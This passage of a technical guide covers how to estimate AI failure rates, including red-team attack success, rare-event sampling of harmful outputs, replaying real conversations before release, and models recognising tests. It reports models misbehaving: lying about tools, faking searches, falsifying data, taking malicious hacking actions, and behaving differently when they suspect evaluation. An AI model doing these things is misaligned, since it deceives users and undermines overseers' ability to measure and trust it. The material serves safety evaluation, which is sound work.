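A simple calculation shows how the average can stay almost flat while the failures spread. Suppose the billing assistant receives ten equally common questions, and each answer depends on one choice between a right token and a wrong one. At temperature 1, the wrong token has a probability of 3% for seven of the questions, 20% for one and 60% for two. Applying the temperature formula gives these failure probabilities:

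| | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven easy questions | 0% | 0.1% | 3% | 15% |
| The one harder question | 0% | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| Each of the two hardest questions | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| **Failure rate over all ten** | **20%** | **15%** | **16%** | **25%** |
| Questions expected to fail at least once in 100 runs | 2 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 10 |

With fully repeatable decoding at temperature zero, the assistant passes the same eight questions and fails the same two on every run, so repeating the test doesn't change its 20% failure rate. At temperature 1, the assistant has a 40% chance of answering each of the two hardest questions correctly, and this gain outweighs the new errors on the other eight. The new errors outweigh the gain only at temperature 2.

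A test at temperature zero can also make a product look safer than it is. If the two hardest questions were not in the sample, the failure rate would be 0% at temperature zero but about 5% at temperature 1. It is safest to test at the temperature customers will get.

Larsen recommends running each prompt three to ten times, depending on the temperature, and taking the majority verdict. This is a sensible way to decide whether a particular prompt usually passes, but it can distort a failure rate. At temperature 1, the majority verdict would probably mark the two hardest questions as failures and the other eight as passes, giving a rate of 20% instead of 16%. The team should instead calculate the rate by averaging over all responses. It will usually learn more from new prompts than from repeats, because responses to the same prompt tend to be alike. Repeats are more useful for finding harmful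 outputs that appear only once in thousands of samples.

Repeated runs are also a weak way to detect errors in use. At temperature 1, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer in at least nine out of ten runs to 94% of the questions in Pinhanez and colleagues' test. But it was consistently wrong on 16% of all questions, and inconsistent and mostly wrong on only 4%. A product that ran each question ten times and flagged inconsistent answers would catch about a fifth of the questions the model gets wrong. Checking whether answers agree does not by itself justify giving a failure mode a good detection rating.

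### Settings to record with a failure rate

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the points at which chance or changing conditions can alter what an AI agent does. Together with the experiments above, their list suggests recording the following with any failure rate:

- The exact model version, the provider, the date of the test and the reasoning effort.
- The temperature, the seed, and any limit on which tokens the software may draw, such as top-p or top-k.
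- The serving software, number format, type and number of chips, batch size and input length, and whether batch-invariant kernels were on.
- The full context that the model received, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, stored memory and available tools. If the search step returns a different policy document, the second run is not a repeat of the first.
- The results that tools returned, since a live database may change between runs.
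- The grader, its instructions and its own temperature. Larsen's Claude grader ran at the default temperature of 1, which may explain some of its inconsistent labels.
- The number of prompts, the number of runs per prompt, and whether the rate counts failing responses, prompts with at least one failure or majority verdicts.

A team that rents its model can't see the batch size or control the server's load. But it can split its test between busy and quiet hours in about the same proportions as its customers' requests, so the measured rate reflects the conditions customers experience.

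## Red-team samples and the estimation of rare harmful outputs

Red-team testers choose prompts they expect to produce harmful output, and they usually rewrite or drop the ones that fail. The attack success rate therefore measures how often the model produces harmful output on the prompts they chose, and an engineer can't use it as the rate in deployment.

### From attack success to occurrence

Suppose testers try to get the shop's billing assistant to write abusive messages, and 5% of their attempts succeed. To estimate how often this will happen in use, the team also needs to know how often customers will try it:

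failure rate = share of traffic that is such an attempt × success per attempt

If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains an attempt to provoke an abusive message, and 5% of attempts succeed, the rate is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 per million conversations. Using the 5% directly would overstate the rate by a factor of 10,000. Where several kinds of attack are common, the team calculates this rate for each kind and adds the results. Abusive messages that the model produces unprovoked need a separate estimate.

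The share of hostile traffic is usually the less certain of the two figures, because red-team tests don't measure it. If the team knows only that the share is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 50 per million, however precisely the testers measured the 5% success rate. Reading real conversations narrows the range slowly. If people read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find three attempted attacks, the 95% interval for the share is about 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000, which puts the failure rate between about 1 and 15 per million. The share can also change after release. Once an attack that works becomes widely known, more people will try it, and their attempts will succeed more often than the testers' did.

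Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that worked, and that researchers allow different numbers of attempts per goal. Chu and colleagues had earlier compared 17 attack techniques. In their tests, a Llama 2 model complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when asked once in plain words. The best technique reached 88%, but with about 50 attempts at each prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain prompts 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of them succeeded at least once. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeated attempts alone seem to explain most of the increase.

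The team therefore has to count attempts the same way in both factors. If a typical attacker tries ten times in one conversation, and each try has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful output, about 40% of such conversations will contain one, and the rate is 40 per million conversations instead of 5.

Some test prompts aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models and treated this as a breach of OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found that answering them would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Such a score can therefore overstate the rate of harmful output even on the test prompts themselves. Red-team tests are better at showing that a failure mode exists than at estimating how often it occurs, but showing that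 it exists is enough reason to list it in the FMEA.

### The same request 10,000 times

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply later. Angell and colleagues measured how often this happens by putting 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without using any attack technique. They collected one response to each request at temperature zero (greedy decoding), and then 10,000 responses at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response:

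| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depends on the number of responses sampled per request. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but on more requests when there were over 1,000 responses per request.

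The 74% is the share of requests that produced a harmful response at least once in 10,000 tries, not the chance of one on a single try. If every request had a 1 in 7,400 chance of a harmful response on each try, the share would also be 74%, but someone who asked only once would almost never see one. The true probabilities varied a great deal between requests, so the average probability can't be calculated from the 74%.

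Grader errors could also account for some of the failures. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 7,400 sound responses would produce the same 74% for a model that never failed. Angell and colleagues used a StrongREJECT grader, and most of the StrongREJECT flags that people checked in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were wrong. The grader was probably more accurate here, at least on some models. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's sound responses, because a higher rate would have raised Olmo's figure. Still, the figures in the right-hand column are best read as approximate.

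### Importance sampling

Generating 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute and would still usually miss a failure with a probability of one in a million. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in 2024 by estimating how often prompts drawn from an artificial distribution would make a language model output one particular token. The model always output its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Harmful responses are harder to study because they are many tokens long and can take many forms. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

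Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew responses from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then gave each response a weight to correct for the alteration. For k responses to one prompt, the estimate is

p(x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model) · h

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other.

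Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response to a prompt once in 10,000 tries, and the altered version gives it in 20% of tries. Each appearance gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. In 1,000 samples from the altered version, the response appears about 200 times, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. With 1,000 samples from the original model, the team would have a 90% chance of never seeing the response.

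The method works badly if the altered version rarely produces some of the original model's failures. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful response once in 10,000 tries, but the altered version gives it only once in 100,000. The true failure probability is now 0.0002. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second response never appears, and the estimate stays at about 0.0001, half the true value. In the other 1%, it appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 0.01, or 50 times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but a single test will probably give one that is too low.

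Angell and colleagues chose their altered version using a tenth of the requests, then drew 1,000 samples for each request. Most of the estimates agreed well with the counts from 10,000 ordinary responses. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They left out requests with no failures among the 10,000 ordinary responses, so the comparison doesn't confirm their smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

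They also estimated how often two of the models hallucinated or flattered the user, using 20 questions for each behaviour. The questions were harmless but leading, such as one about the mating habits of an invented animal. Importance sampling helped more with flattery, which was rarer. Ordinary sampling is often good enough for common failures.

The method requires access to the model's weights, both to make the altered version and to compute the probabilities. A company that rents access to another company's model can't use the method itself and would have to rely on the provider. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering, although they describe how to extend it to reasoning models and longer conversations.

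### How accurate the estimates are

Another team, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), got less accurate results with the same method when they compared it with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method draws only from the original model. It generates many responses in parallel and pauses them at intervals to copy partial responses that seem likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others. It then reweights the responses so that the total probability stays the same. This method also uses the model's internal activity, so a team without access to the model's weights can't use it.

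The table gives average estimates from five runs on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run:

| Type of harmful request | Direct count in 10,000 responses | Angell and colleagues' method | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble was closer in all three cases, but ordinary sampling would have done about as well on the two more common failures. For disinformation, directly counting failures in 1,024 ordinary samples gives a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which matches the variation between runs of the weighted ensemble. The weighted ensemble has a clear advantage only for illegal goods, where its estimates varied by about 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for a direct count.

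Importance sampling can also go wrong when a developer changes the definition of harm and reuses old samples. In a test with a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues first estimated the probability of very toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off at first, but 58% too low at the lowest threshold, because the altered version of the model had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Most versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 2%. A team that expects its content policy to change should plan to draw new samples.

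In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods for producing examples of rare behaviour. They generated 50 million short responses to each of 20 real user prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour as tasks, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The behaviours, such as swearing or using a Chinese character, were easy to find with a text search, so the researchers knew the true rates closely. A method passed a task if at least 10% of its samples showed the behaviour. The researchers then scored how closely those samples resembled the model's own examples of the behaviour.

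No method both used little compute and stayed faithful to the original model. The methods that used little compute stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Training a model on real examples of the behaviour eventually gave better results, but needed about a million runs to match those methods. Samplers based on Angell and colleagues' approach failed 9 of the 21 tasks. The type of behaviour mattered more than its rarity. In a larger set of 108 combinations, these samplers always passed for swearing and always failed for mentions of ChatGPT. The efficiency gain that Angell and colleagues found may therefore not apply to other failure modes.

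Xun and colleagues also used the samplers to estimate the probability of each behaviour. The best method without further adjustment was off by a factor of about four on average, after nearly 4 million model runs. A direct count over 4 million ordinary responses would find about 40 examples of even the rarest behaviour, enough to estimate its rate to within about 30%. The two best low-compute methods were typically off by a factor of 20 to 90. Samplers that closely matched the original model had little systematic error, but the others mostly underestimated the probabilities, as the altered model did in the example above. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a team might decide that a failure is too rare to fix.

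These tasks used a very small model and responses of at most 50 tokens. In a few further tests, the methods also did poorly on larger models and worse on longer responses that needed a language-model grader. For now, a direct count is the safest choice whenever a team can collect enough responses, and an estimate from importance sampling needs checking against direct counts on some less rare failures.

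### How rewording changes the probability

Even an exact probability of a harmful response to one prompt may poorly predict the probability for another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were not intended to get around the target models' safeguards, but they often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for the same request went from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

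These are the most extreme rewordings, and picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the difference. But when the researchers sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful responses did appear sooner.

Suppose users word a request in 25 ways, all equally often. One wording produces harmful output 19% of the time, and the other 24 each do so once in a million tries. The average probability of harmful output is then 0.76%, but a team that tested one of the safer wordings 10,000 times would have a 99% chance of finding nothing. New prompts usually provide more information than repeats, so the team would learn more by trying many wordings a few times each.

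### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A deployed model receives far more prompts than any test contains, and some of them will be riskier than the worst prompt in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how much riskier, using three measures for a set of n prompts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest per-query failure probability of any prompt in the set.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
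- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when a user sends each prompt once, or 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)).

Two imaginary services that each receive 100,000 prompts show how much these measures can differ:

| | Every prompt fails once in 100,000 tries | One prompt fails 90% of the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
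| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 0.9 in 100,000 |

An occurrence rating is based on the failure rate, which is almost the same for both services. The other measures help a team decide what to do about the failures. Blocking one prompt would fix the service on the right but would not help the one on the left. When no single prompt is likely to fail, a team can approximate the failure rate from an aggregate risk A as −ln(1 − A)/n.

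To forecast the risk, Jones and colleagues give each test prompt a score:

score = −ln(−ln p(x))

A higher failure probability gives a higher score. Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under one of its standard models, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as that score rises, once the score is high enough. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

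Suppose the line shows that the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a failure probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | −ln p | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
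| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts that sought dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. In most experiments, they computed the probability of one fixed harmful answer. This takes much less computation than sampling but does not count answers that give the same information in other words. They made forecasts from small sets of prompts and compared the forecasts with the results for much larger sets.

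When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by factors in the hundreds or thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Because each forecast is fitted to only ten points, a few unusual test prompts can change it a great deal.

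The method also worked in a smaller experiment in which the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether any prompt would fail more than half the time. In another experiment, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues had a language model write system prompts for products such as sales and medical assistants, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the evaluated model would, for example, seek more power. They report that the method's predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

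All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers divided one pool of prompts into a small set and a large one. Angell and colleagues likewise used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. Real attackers adapt their prompts to the model, and customers find new uses for it, so forecasts for a released product are likely to be less accurate.

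A forecast for hostile prompts also depends on how many of them the product will receive. If the billing assistant handles 10 million conversations a year and 1 in 10,000 contains an attack, the forecast should cover 1,000 attacks. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, it should cover 10,000, and the highest failure probability in the example above rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 460. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from past usage or a small trial release. A developer with enough recorded traffic can also replay real conversations with a new model.

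## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

To turn a red-team result into a failure rate, a developer has to estimate how often users will send prompts like the red team's. Deployment simulation avoids that step by taking the openings of real conversations and having an unreleased model respond to them. The openings are a random sample of traffic, so attacks are about as rare in the sample as in real use, and the share of the model's responses that fail is a direct forecast of its failure rate after release. In the main test of the method, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared such forecasts with the rates they later measured in ChatGPT.

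### How the method works

Suppose the online shop wants to replace the model behind its billing assistant. Its team would take these steps:

1. Draw customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response, with the system prompt and tools of the live product.
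3. Search the new responses for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, grade every response, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's live traffic and compare the results.

Only the last response comes from the new model. If the team picks a customer's third question, the new model sees the old model's first two answers and writes the third. The forecast therefore misses failures that build up over several of the new model's own responses. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

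The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they respond. GPT-5 Thinking checked the last response in each conversation for 20 categories of failure.

The sample leaves out a good deal of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes Temporary Chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

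Replaying conversations also can't measure how often very rare failures occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lower limit in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measured errors as factors, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 2 if the live rate turns out to be 20 or 5. They made 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Most were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the live rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

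The table shows eight of the categories for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 times |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 times |
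| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 times |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 times |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times |

A correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some failures are over a hundred times as common as others. Any forecast that puts the common failures above the rare ones will correlate well with the live rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts and the old GPT-5.2 rates both had correlations of just under 0.9 with the live rates.

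Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the previous model's rates. The results did not support it (p = 0.66). The forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. The score for a forecast p and a live rate r was

score = −[r · ln p + (1 − r) · ln(1 − p)]

where lower is better. With this formula, an error of a given factor costs about a hundred times as much at a rate of 300 per 100,000 as at 3 per 100,000, so a few common failures dominate the average. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. Without lying about tools, it would have lost by much more. A comparison that depends so heavily on single categories can't settle which method is better on average.

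The simulation was more useful when a rate changed. Its forecast was more accurate than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only 3 of the other 9. For example, lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was almost exactly right. A team that reuses an old occurrence rating will miss such changes.

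OpenAI's usual safety test, Challenging Prompts, uses prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. It covers nine categories of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

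Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which matters to a safety team. Multiplying every forecast by four would have matched or exceeded the live rate in every category except calculator hacking. The factor of four comes from a single release, so it is only a starting point for other products.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, and those for GPT-5.4 were only partly made before release. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released the model. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes. One had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which favoured their method.

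All the figures above use the second set. The first set did not significantly beat either the previous rates (p = 0.64) or rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13). In the final analysis, the advantage over Challenging Prompts is just significant (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

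### Why some forecasts were wrong

The worst forecast, 21 times too low, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search.

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because users send the new model different prompts. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic after release. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

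forecast / live rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / live rate)

The first ratio measures the effect of changed prompts, and the second measures the effect of the replay environment. Suppose the shop's new model gives 20 wrong deadlines per 10,000 responses when replayed on old conversations, 30 when replayed on new ones, and 60 in live use. Changed prompts account for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the forecast is three times too low. If the live rate were 20 instead, the environment factor would be two-thirds, and the forecast would match the live rate because the two errors cancel.

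For GPT-5.4, changed prompts never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the replays on different software from what served ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, better engineering would remove most of the largest errors. But their test covered a few months and a series of similar models. Prompts could change much more when a new model comes with new abilities or tools.

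Like red-team tests, replays may be better for finding failures than for estimating how often they occur. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have found it before release. But it was a fairly common failure, and the only new one in the period, so the result is little evidence of how well the search would find rarer ones.

### How much rates move between releases

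A failure rate can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates in ChatGPT and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. In the categories with the largest changes, however, the rate changed more between models.

Some of the weekly variation is probably chance, since one week's sample contains few examples of the rarest failures. OpenAI also updated system prompts during the deployments. The rest may come from changes in what people ask, for example when students return to school. Williams and colleagues drew their openings from a long period of past traffic, and concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

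A single week is thus a weak basis for an occurrence rating, even if the sample is large. A shop that tests its assistant only in January, when customers are returning Christmas presents, may get a rate that is wrong for June. Several smaller samples spread over the year would show how much the rate varies, and the team could base the rating on the upper end of that range.

### Forecasts for later models

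OpenAI has continued to use replays but has published few checks of new forecasts against the rates observed in deployment. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much.

The GPT-5.6 card reports how closely a replay of GPT-5.5 on its own traffic matched the live rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the error from the replay environment and exclude the effect of changed prompts, so the error of a real forecast could be larger.

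A change in method can greatly affect the estimates, as the harassment figures suggest. In April, OpenAI estimated a rate of 56 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5. In July, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. But when it replayed conversations with both models using the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the sixfold drop between the two cards therefore probably came from the change in method rather than a decline in harassment.

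To avoid such errors, OpenAI now compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one. A team could also multiply the old model's live rate by the ratio of the two replay rates. For harassment in GPT-5.4, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54 per 100,000, which is closer to the live rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. But this adjustment isn't reliable, since across the nine categories of disallowed content it would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.6 to 1.5.

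The rates in both cards describe what the model generates before OpenAI's other safeguards act. OpenAI expects users to see fewer violations than the GPT-5.5 estimates imply. These rates suit an FMEA that scores failures without existing controls, but they would overstate the rate for a product with its filters on.

### What the grader can hide

The same GPT-5 Thinking grader labelled both the replayed and the live responses, so mistakes it makes consistently in both sets don't show up as forecast error. Suppose it catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 10 sound responses in every 100,000. If the true failure rate is 1 per 100,000 in the replay and 5 per 100,000 in live use, the flagged rates are 11 and 15. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of about 1.4, when it is actually off by a factor of 5. A close match between the forecast and live rates is not evidence that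 either rate is correct.

Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and did not adjust the rates for grading errors. At least one grader, the one for fabricated facts, has lower precision, according to OpenAI. Fabricated facts were the most common of the 20 categories in GPT-5.4's live traffic.

Fabricated facts are also a narrower category than hallucinations. The grader looks for statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates that they are not, so it should not count a mistake that the model confidently repeats from its training data. The live rate of 322 per 100,000 therefore does not estimate how often ChatGPT gives false information, which OpenAI has measured separately in live traffic.

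OpenAI wrote the definitions, built the models, graded the responses and holds the private conversations. Outside researchers can check the calculations but can't repeat the study. The published failures, including the null result and the 21-fold error, make OpenAI's report more credible, but they don't replace independent grading.

### Replaying tasks that use tools

A replay is much harder when the model can act. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, the files have changed, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the damage the team is trying to forecast.

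Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses, and tested this with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees. A third model compared the real and simulated versions of each task and tried to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated version in only 11.6% of cases, where perfect imitation would give 50%. The share rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult the original task, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses, and had read-only access to network services.

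There is also some evidence that replays produce realistic failure rates, which realistic tool responses alone do not guarantee. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, the failure rates were roughly within the margin of error of the live rates.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor checked for serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). With 34 flags, the 95% interval for Astra is about 0.04% to 0.09%, not accounting for the monitor's mistakes. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 42.6% of cases, so this simulation was somewhat easier to spot than the earlier one. OpenAI regards the results as evidence about its internal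 use of the model, not as a direct measure of how it will behave for customers.

The billing assistant needs only a simple version of this. If the new model searches for the same words as the old one, the team can return the documents that the old search found. Otherwise, the team has to run the new search on a copy of the policy documents from the date of the original conversation.

### Tests that models can recognise

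A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues used three measures to estimate how often GPT-5.2 might recognise one. In the first, a separate copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was real traffic or a test. In the other two, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning, once for statements that it was being tested for alignment and once for any thoughts about oversight, such as how someone might grade the response.

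| Measure | Real traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning considers oversight | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included public and private sets of coding tasks, mathematics questions and alignment scenarios. The detector often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real traffic for a test, the user tended to be trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

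Replayed conversations looked much more like real ones. OpenAI reports that the detector labelled 5.1% of them as tests, and that the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic on all three measures. In a forum discussion of the work, Williams and colleagues say that tool errors and files that change unexpectedly can trigger suspicion in real use as well as in simulations.

The detector's near-perfect score shows that a model can recognise these tests when asked, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed during each test or behaved differently as a result. In the capability tests, for example, its reasoning never mentioned an alignment test. But if recognition does affect behaviour, the measured failure rate will average responses where the model suspects a test with responses where it doesn't. Suppose a model gives harmful output in 0.2% of responses when it suspects a test and in 1% when it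 doesn't. If it suspects half of the test prompts, the measured rate would be 0.6%. In live use, where it rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 1%.

Tests can also overstate harm, because a model may be careless if it thinks nothing is real. The UK AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through difficult simulated hacking exercises, and the model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In its reasoning, the model often considered that the setting might be simulated. According to OpenAI, the institute does not yet know how far this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the 12% rate greatly overstates the danger in real use.

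Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of the samples run at maximum reasoning effort by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

Replays may be losing some of their advantage as models improve. In the 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but that traffic came from several models, so it isn't an exact comparison. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol across all the tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better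 result, though a model could also recognise a test without writing it down.

An analyst should treat a rate from a staged test as a rate for test conditions, because it could be too high or too low for live use by an unknown amount. The error is likely to be largest for deception, sabotage and other behaviour that a model might hide from a tester. By contrast, a billing assistant that misreads a refund policy will probably do so whether or not it detects a test.

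### Public conversations as a substitute

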